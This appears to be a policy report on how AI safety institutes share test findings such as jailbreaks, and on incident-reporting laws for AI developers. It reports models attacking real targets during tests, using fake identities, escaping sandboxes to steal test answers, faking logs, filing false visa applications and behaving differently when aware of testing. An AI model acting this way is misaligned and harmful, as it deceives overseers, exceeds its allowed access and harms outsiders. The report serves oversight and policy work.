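The network's members could publish their general advice on testing at little risk, but test findings are harder to share. If an institute's testers discover a jailbreak that makes a widely used model explain a dangerous biological procedure, the developer needs the prompt to fix the model. Other institutes could try the prompt on the models they test, but a criminal could also use it.

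The institute first has to identify who would benefit from the finding and what they would do differently. It also has to consider who could misuse the finding and how long the danger would last. Different parties may own different parts of the finding. The institute's staff wrote the prompt, but the transcript may include the model's internal reasoning, which the developer treats as confidential, and a detail from a foreign institute may be subject to originator control. The institute's agreement with the developer may also forbid it to share even what it owns.

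### Thurnherr's two tests

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, worked out a first set of answers for the British and American institutes, which have the most direct access to frontier developers. Thurnherr begins by asking whether sharing would do any good, either by building agreement about risks, by building trust or by helping other institutes do their work. If it would, two tests follow:

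1. Is the information proprietary or otherwise sensitive for a company?
2. If it leaked, could it help somebody build more capable models or increase the risks to national security?

If both answers are a clear no, the institute shares the information with the whole network by default. If either answer is yes, it withholds the information from the network for now, although it might still tell a trusted ally. It decides the remaining cases one by one.

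| Group | What Thurnherr puts in it |
|---|---|
| "No brainers": share by default | Lessons about running an institute; standards for evaluations and for risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area": decide case by case | Preliminary research; detailed evaluation methods; risk estimates and capability forecasts; results of tests on released models; results of pre-release tests, once the model is out |
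| "High trust": keep from the network for now | Results of pre-release tests, while the model is still unreleased; pre-deployment access; model weights, training data and other company secrets; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

The treatment of a result can depend on whether the model has been released. Before release, a leak could show competitors what is coming, and the developer might stop cooperating with the institute that caused it. Detailed methods are in the middle group because elicitation techniques can also help malicious users. Even a forecast can be risky if a thief could use it to decide which model to steal.

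Thurnherr made these placements by judgement, without data on past leaks, and concedes that the categories are too broad. Scores for reading comprehension and for help with biological weapons are both test results, but institutes should not handle them the same way. Thurnherr also leaves some drawbacks of sharing out of the two tests, such as the risk that institutes all adopt the same method and miss the same mistake. The 2024 mathematics test supports this concern, since the institutes found their software faults only because each had written its own code.

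### What has changed since 2025

Some results that Thurnherr would have shared only with a small group now go straight to the public. UK AISI has published results on pre-release versions of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and stated the unflattering result in the title of *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

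Developers publish such results themselves in system cards, their documents about new models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, reports that, according to the card, the British institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks.

When a developer consents to publication, Thurnherr's first test no longer prevents it. The institute must still apply the second test, because a developer can agree to release information that would help an attacker.

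The supply of information has also become less certain. Thurnherr expected the British and American institutes to know more than the others, but warned that this advantage might not last. The US Center has since stopped publishing its research, and in September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left the British institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time.

Agents have created another problem because Thurnherr's list covers cyber incidents at AI companies but has no entry for an attack carried out by a model that an institute is testing. The British institute had such an incident to report in July 2026.

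### The Canadian and industry schemes

The Canadian institute's approach to sharing findings depends on the recipient, and ISED's July 2026 proposal distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and designated evaluation networks, may receive more sensitive material under appropriate controls. Developers may need every detail of a weakness to fix it.

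Transparency is the default, with exceptions for dangerous content, jailbreaks and test questions that developers might use for training. Evaluators who hold back a dangerous set of questions can still explain how they built and checked it, and write harmless examples in the same style. They can keep part of an ordinary benchmark secret to protect it. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the secret ones, its training data probably included the published ones.

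In the passage most important for information sharing, the Canadian institute suggests that evaluators could securely send jailbreak methods to developers or to government institutions, such as members of the AI institutes' network. This would give the network a role in passing on red-team findings. However, this is one institute's proposal, and the members' agreed best practice excludes red-teaming.

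The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, has a more cautious scheme for biological evaluations. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sets out three tiers, based on discussions with experts:

- **Public:** the research question, the general field, broad methods, main findings and limitations.
- **Trusted networks:** fully specified threat models (detailed accounts of how an attacker could cause harm), in-depth methods and detailed analysis.
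- **Private:** specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets.

The private tier is for those who need the information to make a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency. Details of a weakness can go to more people after the developer has fixed it or after a set period (the Forum gives 12 months as an example). Before then, an evaluator can tell trusted networks that a weakness exists without identifying the model or the method.

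An evaluation's results can change which tier its information belongs in. Evaluators would normally name the model they tested, but not if this would direct attackers to one with poor safeguards. Some experts also want more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous capability, because outsiders need the details to check such a claim. The experts could not agree on how much to publish about elicitation, so the Forum put most information about it in the middle tier.

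### Where the schemes disagree

The table applies the three schemes to the same material. Thurnherr has no separate category for jailbreaks, so the entry for them comes from applying the two tests.

| Material | Thurnherr | ISED | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results for a released model | Case by case | Public | Public, unless they reveal a weakness |
| Detailed elicitation methods | Case by case | Public if safe; otherwise trusted bodies | Mostly trusted networks |
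| Dangerous test questions | Case by case, as part of the method | Vetted recipients who need them | Mostly private |
| A working jailbreak | At most a trusted ally | Developer and trusted bodies, possibly the whole network | Only those who need it to act, until a fix or a set date |

The schemes differ most on when to share the working jailbreak. Under the Canadian proposal, nine foreign institutes could receive it as soon as the sender trusted their security, while under the Forum's, most of them would have to wait.

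The authors may disagree partly because they write from different positions. A developer suffers much of the harm when a weakness in its model becomes known, while an institute far from the leading companies depends on others for its information. Thurnherr wrote from the viewpoint of two governments that had frontier developers to protect.

A foreign institute can often do something with the jailbreak that the developer cannot, because a developer can repair only its own model. An institute that tests both that model and a competitor's is well placed to find out whether the method works on both. This is a good reason to send the full method to institutes that are testing similar models, but not to those that would only file it.

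The Forum's waiting period does not suit every case either. Anthropic followed Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 within months, so a 12-month wait could outlast the model. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the wait may be too short, because the developer cannot fix copies that people already have and a jailbreak may still work on them years later.

### The chance of a leak

Each new recipient of a finding makes a leak more likely. The network has ten members, so an institute that tells all the others has nine recipients. If each independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the finding while it is still dangerous, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent.

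For *n* recipients who each have a probability *p* of leaking, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, so it helps to try other values:

| Recipients | 1% risk each | 2% risk each | 5% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 3% | 6% | 14% |
| 9 | 9% | 17% | 37% |

Institutes will not all be equally secure. Suppose eight have a 1 per cent risk and the ninth has a 10 per cent risk. The average is still 2 per cent and the total is still about 17 per cent. Leaving out the weakest institute cuts the total to under 8 per cent, while leaving out any other would hardly change it. The sender therefore needs to know how each recipient stores its files, which matters more than the exact number of recipients.

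The calculation also makes the simplifying assumption that the copies leak independently. If they were all on one server and could leak only together, the chance of a leak would be 2 per cent instead of 17. But that server would be a more attractive target, so the chance might be higher than 2 per cent.

Removing detail mainly reduces the harm from a leak. Suppose leaking the full jailbreak would do 100 units of harm and leaking a general description would do 10. Sending the full version to all nine institutes then has an expected harm of about 17 units. Sending the full version to two institutes and the description to the other seven lowers that to about 5.3 units, a cut of about two-thirds, and all nine still learn that the problem exists.

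The seven cannot reproduce the result, so they have to trust the sender's judgement. They may also be unable to tell whether a model their own government uses has the same weakness. With only two full copies, fewer people could notice a fault in the original test.

The calculation overstates the risk added by sharing if someone else would soon have found the same jailbreak. If the jailbreak has a 30 per cent chance of becoming public anyway, independently of the recipients' security, sharing it with nine institutes raises the chance of exposure to about 42 per cent, an increase of about 12 percentage points.

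An institute can use these numbers to decide about each recipient separately. If each recipient carries a 2 per cent risk, the first adds 2 percentage points to the total risk and the ninth still adds about 1.7. Sharing with a particular recipient is justified only if what it would do with the finding is worth roughly that much additional risk.

### The Mythos 5 test of July 2026

UK AISI made these choices about an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber challenge that staff ran 122 times with seven models. Agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. To measure their full abilities, the institute gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

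In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm.

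The institute accepted part of the blame. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task seem impossible within the agent's limits. But in other runs the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed.

Before UK AISI published its first account on 4 August, it told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with the company to notify the users the model had contacted. It also approached other affected parties and began arranging an independent review by METR, a non-profit evaluator.

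On 23 October the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of why the model had behaved this way. In the institute's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point just before the attack and changed the summary Mythos 5 was working from. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue in a simulation, where it could not harm anyone.

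With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. When asked directly, it often said that the attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The researchers also built 100 other simulated scenarios and tested eight models on them.

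Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model overstepped. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reported that the company judged the behaviour severe. Anthropic and the UK AISI disagreed about why newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the explanation as either improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues thought awareness might explain part of the improvement in Opus 5.5. Other institutes that rely on simulated tests need to know about this disagreement, because a model that recognises a test may behave worse outside it.

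Under an agreement between the institute and the company, a small number of researchers on each side worked with complete transcripts, and a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. METR was also to receive the transcripts for its review. The arrangement closely resembles the tiered sharing in the published schemes, although no other government institute appears in it.

### What could have gone to other institutes earlier

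In its August account, UK AISI does not list any foreign institute among those it notified, though it may have warned some privately. A warning on 28 or 29 July could have been two sentences long, one reporting that models had attacked real targets during cyber tests with open internet access and one advising institutes to restrict that access and check their old logs. It would have contained no company secrets and nothing an attacker could use.

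Other organisations found similar problems that week. OpenAI reports that Irregular, which tests its models, told it of another incident on 29 July. The next day Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, which it had discovered by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the access to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

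Even that review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. An institute might likewise have had an unnoticed incident in its own logs, and a warning would have given it a reason to look.

| Material | Publication | When other institutes could have had it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about internet access and old logs | 4 August | 28 or 29 July |
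| Practical changes to security | 1 October | August, as a draft |
| Simulated test for similar conduct | First results by 28 September | September, if they were testing similar models |
| Complete transcripts | Excerpts on 23 October | Only with Anthropic's consent and for a specific purpose |

The second row refers to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which explains the institute's new controls so that others can use them. UK AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests in the meantime. An institute abroad that was still running such tests would have benefited from even an unfinished draft.

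The complete transcripts, however, fail both of Thurnherr's tests. They contain Mythos 5's unedited reasoning and show how it tried to deceive people. They also identify members of the public, who had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

The information was valuable. Anthropic cited the recent disclosures about cyber tests when it raised its estimate of the risk of misaligned models causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Other governments were making similar assessments with less information.

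ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions the British institute's account of the incident but does not establish that this openness was why Anthropic reportedly withheld the model. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that Anthropic had previously let the institute test Mythos 5, even though that model was otherwise restricted to selected American organisations after a US government review. By October, Järviniemi and colleagues were running experiments on Mythos 5.1 with its cyber filters off, so any loss of access was temporary.

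### What the law allows

An institute that wants to share a finding has to comply with its own country's law and also consider the recipient's.

In most countries, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Model weights and unpublished training methods usually qualify. It is less clear whether a test score does, particularly if the institute produced it with its own questions. In the United States, federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority can face criminal charges under the Trade Secrets Act, so officials there will want written permission before they send abroad anything that might be a trade secret.

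Once a foreign institute holds a document, people in that country may be able to request it under freedom of information law. The United Kingdom's Freedom of Information Act has an absolute exemption for information that a public body received in confidence, if the supplier could sue over its disclosure as a breach of confidence. This can protect a developer's files, but it doesn't normally cover results that the institute produced itself. To withhold those, the institute would have to rely on exemptions such as those for commercial interests or national security, which require it to weigh the public interest.

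Canada's Access to Information Act generally requires officials to refuse requests for information that a foreign government supplied in confidence, unless that government consents. A British institute should therefore mark a sensitive finding as confidential before sending it to Ottawa.

Classified findings can go only to people with the right security clearance and a need to know, and normally only to countries with a suitable security agreement. The results of the classified test under Executive Order 14409 are therefore unlikely to reach all ten members. Intelligence agencies often write a less sensitive version of a report, known as a tear line, for wider release. Writing that version along with the original is much easier than negotiating it later.

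Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article preserves their duties to exchange information and issue warnings. It also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. But most AI institutes are not regulators, so it is doubtful whether they qualify. The AI Office may have to remove confidential details before sending them findings, or ask the company for permission.

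A developer that voluntarily lets the British institute test its model may object if the findings reach the AI Office, which can use them in deciding whether to investigate. Confidentiality rules limit who sees a document, but a regulator that has read it still knows what it contains. The sender and the AI Office should agree before sharing a finding whether it is for research only.

Agreements with developers are often the tightest limit on what an institute can share, and also the easiest for it to change. An institute should at least secure the right to share some information without asking the developer, such as its own test methods, faults in its own equipment and urgent warnings that reveal no company secrets. For more sensitive findings, the agreement should name the institutes that may receive them and set a deadline for the developer to answer a request to share.

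A developer could still avoid sharing by calling everything confidential. Anthropic's practice with its own risk reports suggests a remedy. The company removes text from the public version if it would increase the risk of misuse, or if it is commercially sensitive and the public benefit does not justify releasing it. It gives some outside reviewers the removed text and asks whether the cuts were appropriate. An agreement with an institute could provide for a similar check by a reviewer both sides choose before any dispute arises.

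## Getting incident reports from AI developers to a public authority

An AI institute can decide what to share about its own tests, but most incidents happen on developers' computers, where officials cannot see them. A partner abroad will normally learn of an incident only if the developer reports it to a government that is free to pass the information on.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information with one another about safety or security flaws in their models, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Few details of how they use the agreement are public, and it gives governments no right to see what the companies exchange. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the industry body behind the agreement, warns against confusing such sharing with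 incident reporting. Companies share information mainly to help their peers protect themselves, whereas an authority needs a report to find out what happened and act.

### What developers have to report

The European Union has the broadest binding reporting duty. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (in practice, the most capable models) must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.

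The EU's code of practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers "critical safety incidents". New York and Illinois define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It has four categories:

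- theft or alteration of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

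A developer must report such an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

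New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

The US federal government began setting up its own incident reporting process in October 2026 without passing a law. On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this. The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building the reporting system. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the members discussed no new laws or rules. The task force has 120 days,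 until 12 February 2027, to settle the government's approach.

The next day the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight, even if no outsider is harmed. A *control near miss* is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. These definitions cover far more than California's, but they leave out actions directed by an attacker, for example through malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

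Companies therefore face a strongly worded demand that states no penalty, and they may ignore the detailed guidance that comes with it. They might still comply for fear of other measures, such as the export controls that the official designing the system has threatened to use, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Congress could also create a firmer duty. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill described in *Congress moves at tech pace*, combines incident reporting with independent audits and would override state law in three areas.

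The United Kingdom has no comparable duty. In 2024 a think tank warned that the responsible department lacked "a central, up-to-date picture" of AI incidents, according to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*. Older laws cover some cases. For example, if an AI agent exposes personal data, the organisation responsible for the data must usually tell the Information Commissioner within 72 hours. But the commissioner has no general duty to forward such reports to the AI Security Institute.

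| Regime | Trigger | Deadline for first report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Act: without undue delay; code: 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
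| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |
| US federal process | Task force: any incident involving a company's model; agencies' practices: control incidents and near misses | "Immediately" for the task force | None stated |
| United Kingdom | No duty specific to AI | None | None |

### Where a report can go next

The EU's reporting duty is the only one that requires developers to send reports directly to a member of the AI institutes' network. Article 78's limits on sharing confidential information with institutes abroad also apply to these reports.

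| Regime | Recipient | An AI institute? | Confidentiality | Who else may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Yes | Article 78 of the AI Act | Foreign regulators, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | No | Exempt from public records requests | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
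| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No | Broadly follows California | No clear route abroad |
| US federal process | Task force; NIST, NSA and CISA | Partly, because NIST is the US Center's parent | No published rule | No published rule |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, if the developer chooses | Yes | Set by agreement | Usually needs the developer's consent |

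California's list of who else may receive a report does not include foreign governments. A report filed with the state would probably have to go through the US federal government to reach the British or Japanese government, and officials would have to weigh trade secrets and national security before sending it to the federal government. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. An institute abroad could learn from it, but not in time to respond to a current danger.

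Arnold and Llerena object that some states restrict what their agencies can do with assessments of internal use. These assessments may be the most important for national security because they cover models that nobody outside the company can examine. Arnold and Llerena argue that the assessments are much less useful if they stay in a state agency that lacks the expertise or authority to act on them.

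The US Center helped write the federal practices, so it is well placed to receive voluntary reports. Hoefer describes channels for sharing incidents and near misses with NIST and the other two agencies. It is still unclear how much of this information could go to foreign institutes. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the report of a May workshop with more than 400 participants and lists incident information sharing as an area for future work.

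### The Hugging Face breach under each regime

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board they could use without human involvement, and that 700 joined the attack.

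The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models as the source on 21 July.

Under California's law, only the deception category could have applied, because the breach caused no deaths or injuries and nothing like a billion dollars in damage. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena tested the case against each part of that category:

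1. *Did the models deceive their developer?* They had bypassed its restrictions, but the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide this.
2. *Did it happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour?* Arguably yes, because the test was meant to elicit hacking on set tasks and not an attack on a real company.
3. *Did it show a materially increased catastrophic risk?* This was the hardest part to establish, since the financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt.

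On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Later that month two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation which found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding makes deception much easier to argue than it was in July, though it does not settle whether catastrophic risk had increased. Officials had reached their view before some of the most relevant evidence was public. A law that makes reporting depend on such evidence will miss incidents, because authorities often need the report to start looking for the evidence.

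Someone other than OpenAI could also have reported the breach. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes users and victims among those who can report incidents, and California's portal accepts reports from the public. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review anyone else's.

OpenAI did notify the authorities in the EU. The case probably counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches. OpenAI knew of its models' role by 21 July, so the deadline would have expired no later than 26 July. The company may have reported as a precaution rather than because it believed it had a legal duty. GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent external investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

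METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI let them. They covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore mostly about what the agents did, with little on what OpenAI's managers could have done to stop them.

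In May, nearly two months before the main breach, OpenAI's agents hijacked users' accounts on Hugging Face and looked for weaknesses in the site, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). If OpenAI had recognised and reported this activity, Hugging Face could have strengthened its defences, and other developers could have checked their own agents.

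### Anthropic reports its own models

Anthropic itself found the visa applications that one of its models had submitted, one in May and 19 in August. It discovered these and other incidents in late September, contacted the State Department on 8 October, and informed the task force and published a report the next day. Another of its models had sent Philadelphia's police a false homicide tip in July, which Anthropic also discovered in late September and reported to the police in early October.

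None of these events clearly triggered a legal duty to report. The false visa applications injured nobody and had no obvious connection with catastrophic risk, so California's law probably did not apply. The systems concerned were not in the EU. The applications do fit the federal definition of a control incident, but the agencies published that definition only a week later.

A short reporting deadline would have made little difference, because only about two weeks passed between discovery and notification, while more than four months passed between the first visa application and its discovery. Any deadline that starts on discovery, including California's, gives a company that rarely checks its logs more time to report an incident than a company that checks them daily. Late detection also caused most of the roughly two-month delay that Philadelphia's police complained about.

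The task force responded by demanding that Anthropic fully inform the affected organisations and the public, and help anyone harmed. It also warned all companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would have consequences. Officials have good reason to be angry when a company's model files false applications on a government website. But if coming forward mainly brings public criticism, a company with a similar incident that nobody else has noticed may keep quiet.

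### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's brief of September 2026, written by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations for state and EU rules. They address most of the weaknesses in these two cases:

- **Near misses.** Reporting duties should cover them, so that authorities might hear of something like the May probing before an attack succeeds.
- **Training, testing and internal use.** Incidents would count even if the developer had not released the model. This would put beyond doubt that cases such as the Hugging Face breach are covered.
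- **Independent investigation.** The law would require one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so developers could no longer avoid it by withholding consent.
- **Agent attribution.** People need more reliable ways to establish whose agent did something. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it several days before OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own.
- **Preserved data.** Rules would specify which records developers have to keep, because investigators cannot reconstruct an agent's actions without them.
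- **Safe harbour.** Governments would test arrangements that protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.
- **Follow-up.** Developers would have to plan repairs, authorities would check that they had made them, and other companies would learn the lessons.

Preserving data is probably the most urgent of these, because a government can extend a reporting deadline or commission an investigation later but cannot recover deleted logs. Preserved data also supports independent investigation, which matters more than the length of the first report. Senator Ed Markey has proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). If Congress gave the board the power to demand records, it could set its questions without the developer's agreement.

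GovAI's plan covers recipients abroad in less detail. Its last recommendation is to spread lessons across the industry, and an AI institute in another country would benefit only if the authority shared them with it too.

### Cost and trivial reports

Critics of wider reporting can point to its cost. In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and said its own stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a technology executive who doubted that smaller competitors could absorb such costs as easily as OpenAI. That is a serious objection to expensive monitoring rules that apply equally to all developers. OpenAI may also hope that such rules will slow its rivals.

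Filing a report is a much smaller burden. California's form asks for four pieces of information, and most of the work is finding out what happened, which a responsible company would do anyway. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple first notice, followed by a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident, so that engineers do not have to write to officials while still trying to stop an agent.

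California can also let developers avoid duplicate reporting. Its Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's own reporting rules if it finds the standard at least substantially equivalent to them. The standard can be just a guidance document. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to meet the federal standard breaks California law, so the state could give legal force to voluntary federal guidance.

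The number of reports is a more difficult problem. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tests a year and one in a thousand produces a near miss. It would have to file 1,000 reports a year, or about four every working day, and an office with a small staff could easily overlook an important one. If authorities respond by setting a very high threshold, the rule would again exclude the Hugging Face breach.

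A better solution is to match the reporting procedure to the event. A developer could report each case in which an agent gets out of its test environment or affects an outsider individually, within days. It could report other near misses every three months as counts by type, with a few full examples. California already receives quarterly summaries of developers' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, and it could collect these counts through the same channel. An authority could then ask for the records behind any unexpected increase.

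Authorities should be careful when they compare near-miss counts between companies, because a company that searches its logs thoroughly will report more near misses than one that barely looks. Well-informed port inspectors find more illegal waste for the same reason. Penalising high counts would discourage companies from searching.

### Legal exposure and candour

Openness about incidents carries legal risk. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in the autumn (Abdullahi, *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks*, 2026). On 16 November he sued, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). OpenAI complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out" the company (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*,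 2026).

The lawsuit does not show that OpenAI would have been safer saying nothing, because Hugging Face had already made the breach public and investigators might well have traced it. But Hoefer warns that a prosecutor can learn from a detailed report what a company's engineers knew and when, so lawyers will advise their clients to write as little as possible.

A company's financial incentive to report an incident depends on penalties, detection and legal protection. Let *L* be what an incident costs the company once it becomes known, *F* the fine for not reporting it, and *p* the chance that somebody else reveals it. Reporting costs *L*, while silence costs *p*(*L* + *F*) on average. On these figures alone, a company saves money by reporting only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *F*).

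| Situation | Cost if the company reports | Fine for silence | Chance of discovery above which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | 91% |
| The same fine with a safe harbour | $2.5 million | $1 million | 23% |
| A much larger fine, no safe harbour | $10 million | $100 million | 9% |

The costs are invented, and the second row assumes that a safe harbour removes three-quarters of the cost for a company that reports and none for a company that stays silent. EU rules allow a fine of $100 million for a company with a turnover of several billion dollars. The formula leaves out other reasons to report, such as a company's reputation and its staff's sense of responsibility. Anthropic, for example, came forward without a clear duty to do so. But a government should not rely on those reasons when the law makes staying silent so much cheaper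 than reporting.

American officials have disagreed about legal protection for AI companies. In September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government would not act as a liability shield for them (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force urged federal agencies to limit liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. This source is a software company's blog post that relies on an unnamed official, so the claim needs confirmation. Even if the claim is accurate, a recommendation to federal agencies would not stop California or a private claimant from suing.

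US environmental law offers a tested way to encourage companies to report their own violations. Under its audit policy, the EPA can waive the part of a civil penalty that reflects how serious a violation was. To qualify in full, a company must find the violation through its own systematic checks, disclose it within 21 days and normally correct it within 60. It must find and disclose the violation before a regulator or third party would have found it. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious actual harm.

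On similar terms, Anthropic might have qualified for protection over the visa applications, which it found itself and reported within about two weeks. OpenAI would not have qualified over the main Hugging Face breach, because the victim disclosed it first, but it might have qualified over the May probing if it had reported that promptly. The protection would go to companies that actively look for problems. It should cover only penalties, so that people who suffer harm can still claim compensation and investigators can still use the facts.

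### How environmental law finds violations

Environmental authorities depend less on candour. A large factory usually needs a permit to operate, and the permit limits what it may release into the air or water. The operator must measure its emissions and regularly send in the results, even when nothing has gone wrong. Under the US Clean Water Act, a permit holder must also report within 24 hours any breach that may endanger health or the environment, and anyone who knowingly falsifies the data commits a crime. The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive requires operators to submit monitoring results at least once a year and to tell the authority immediately if they breach their permits.

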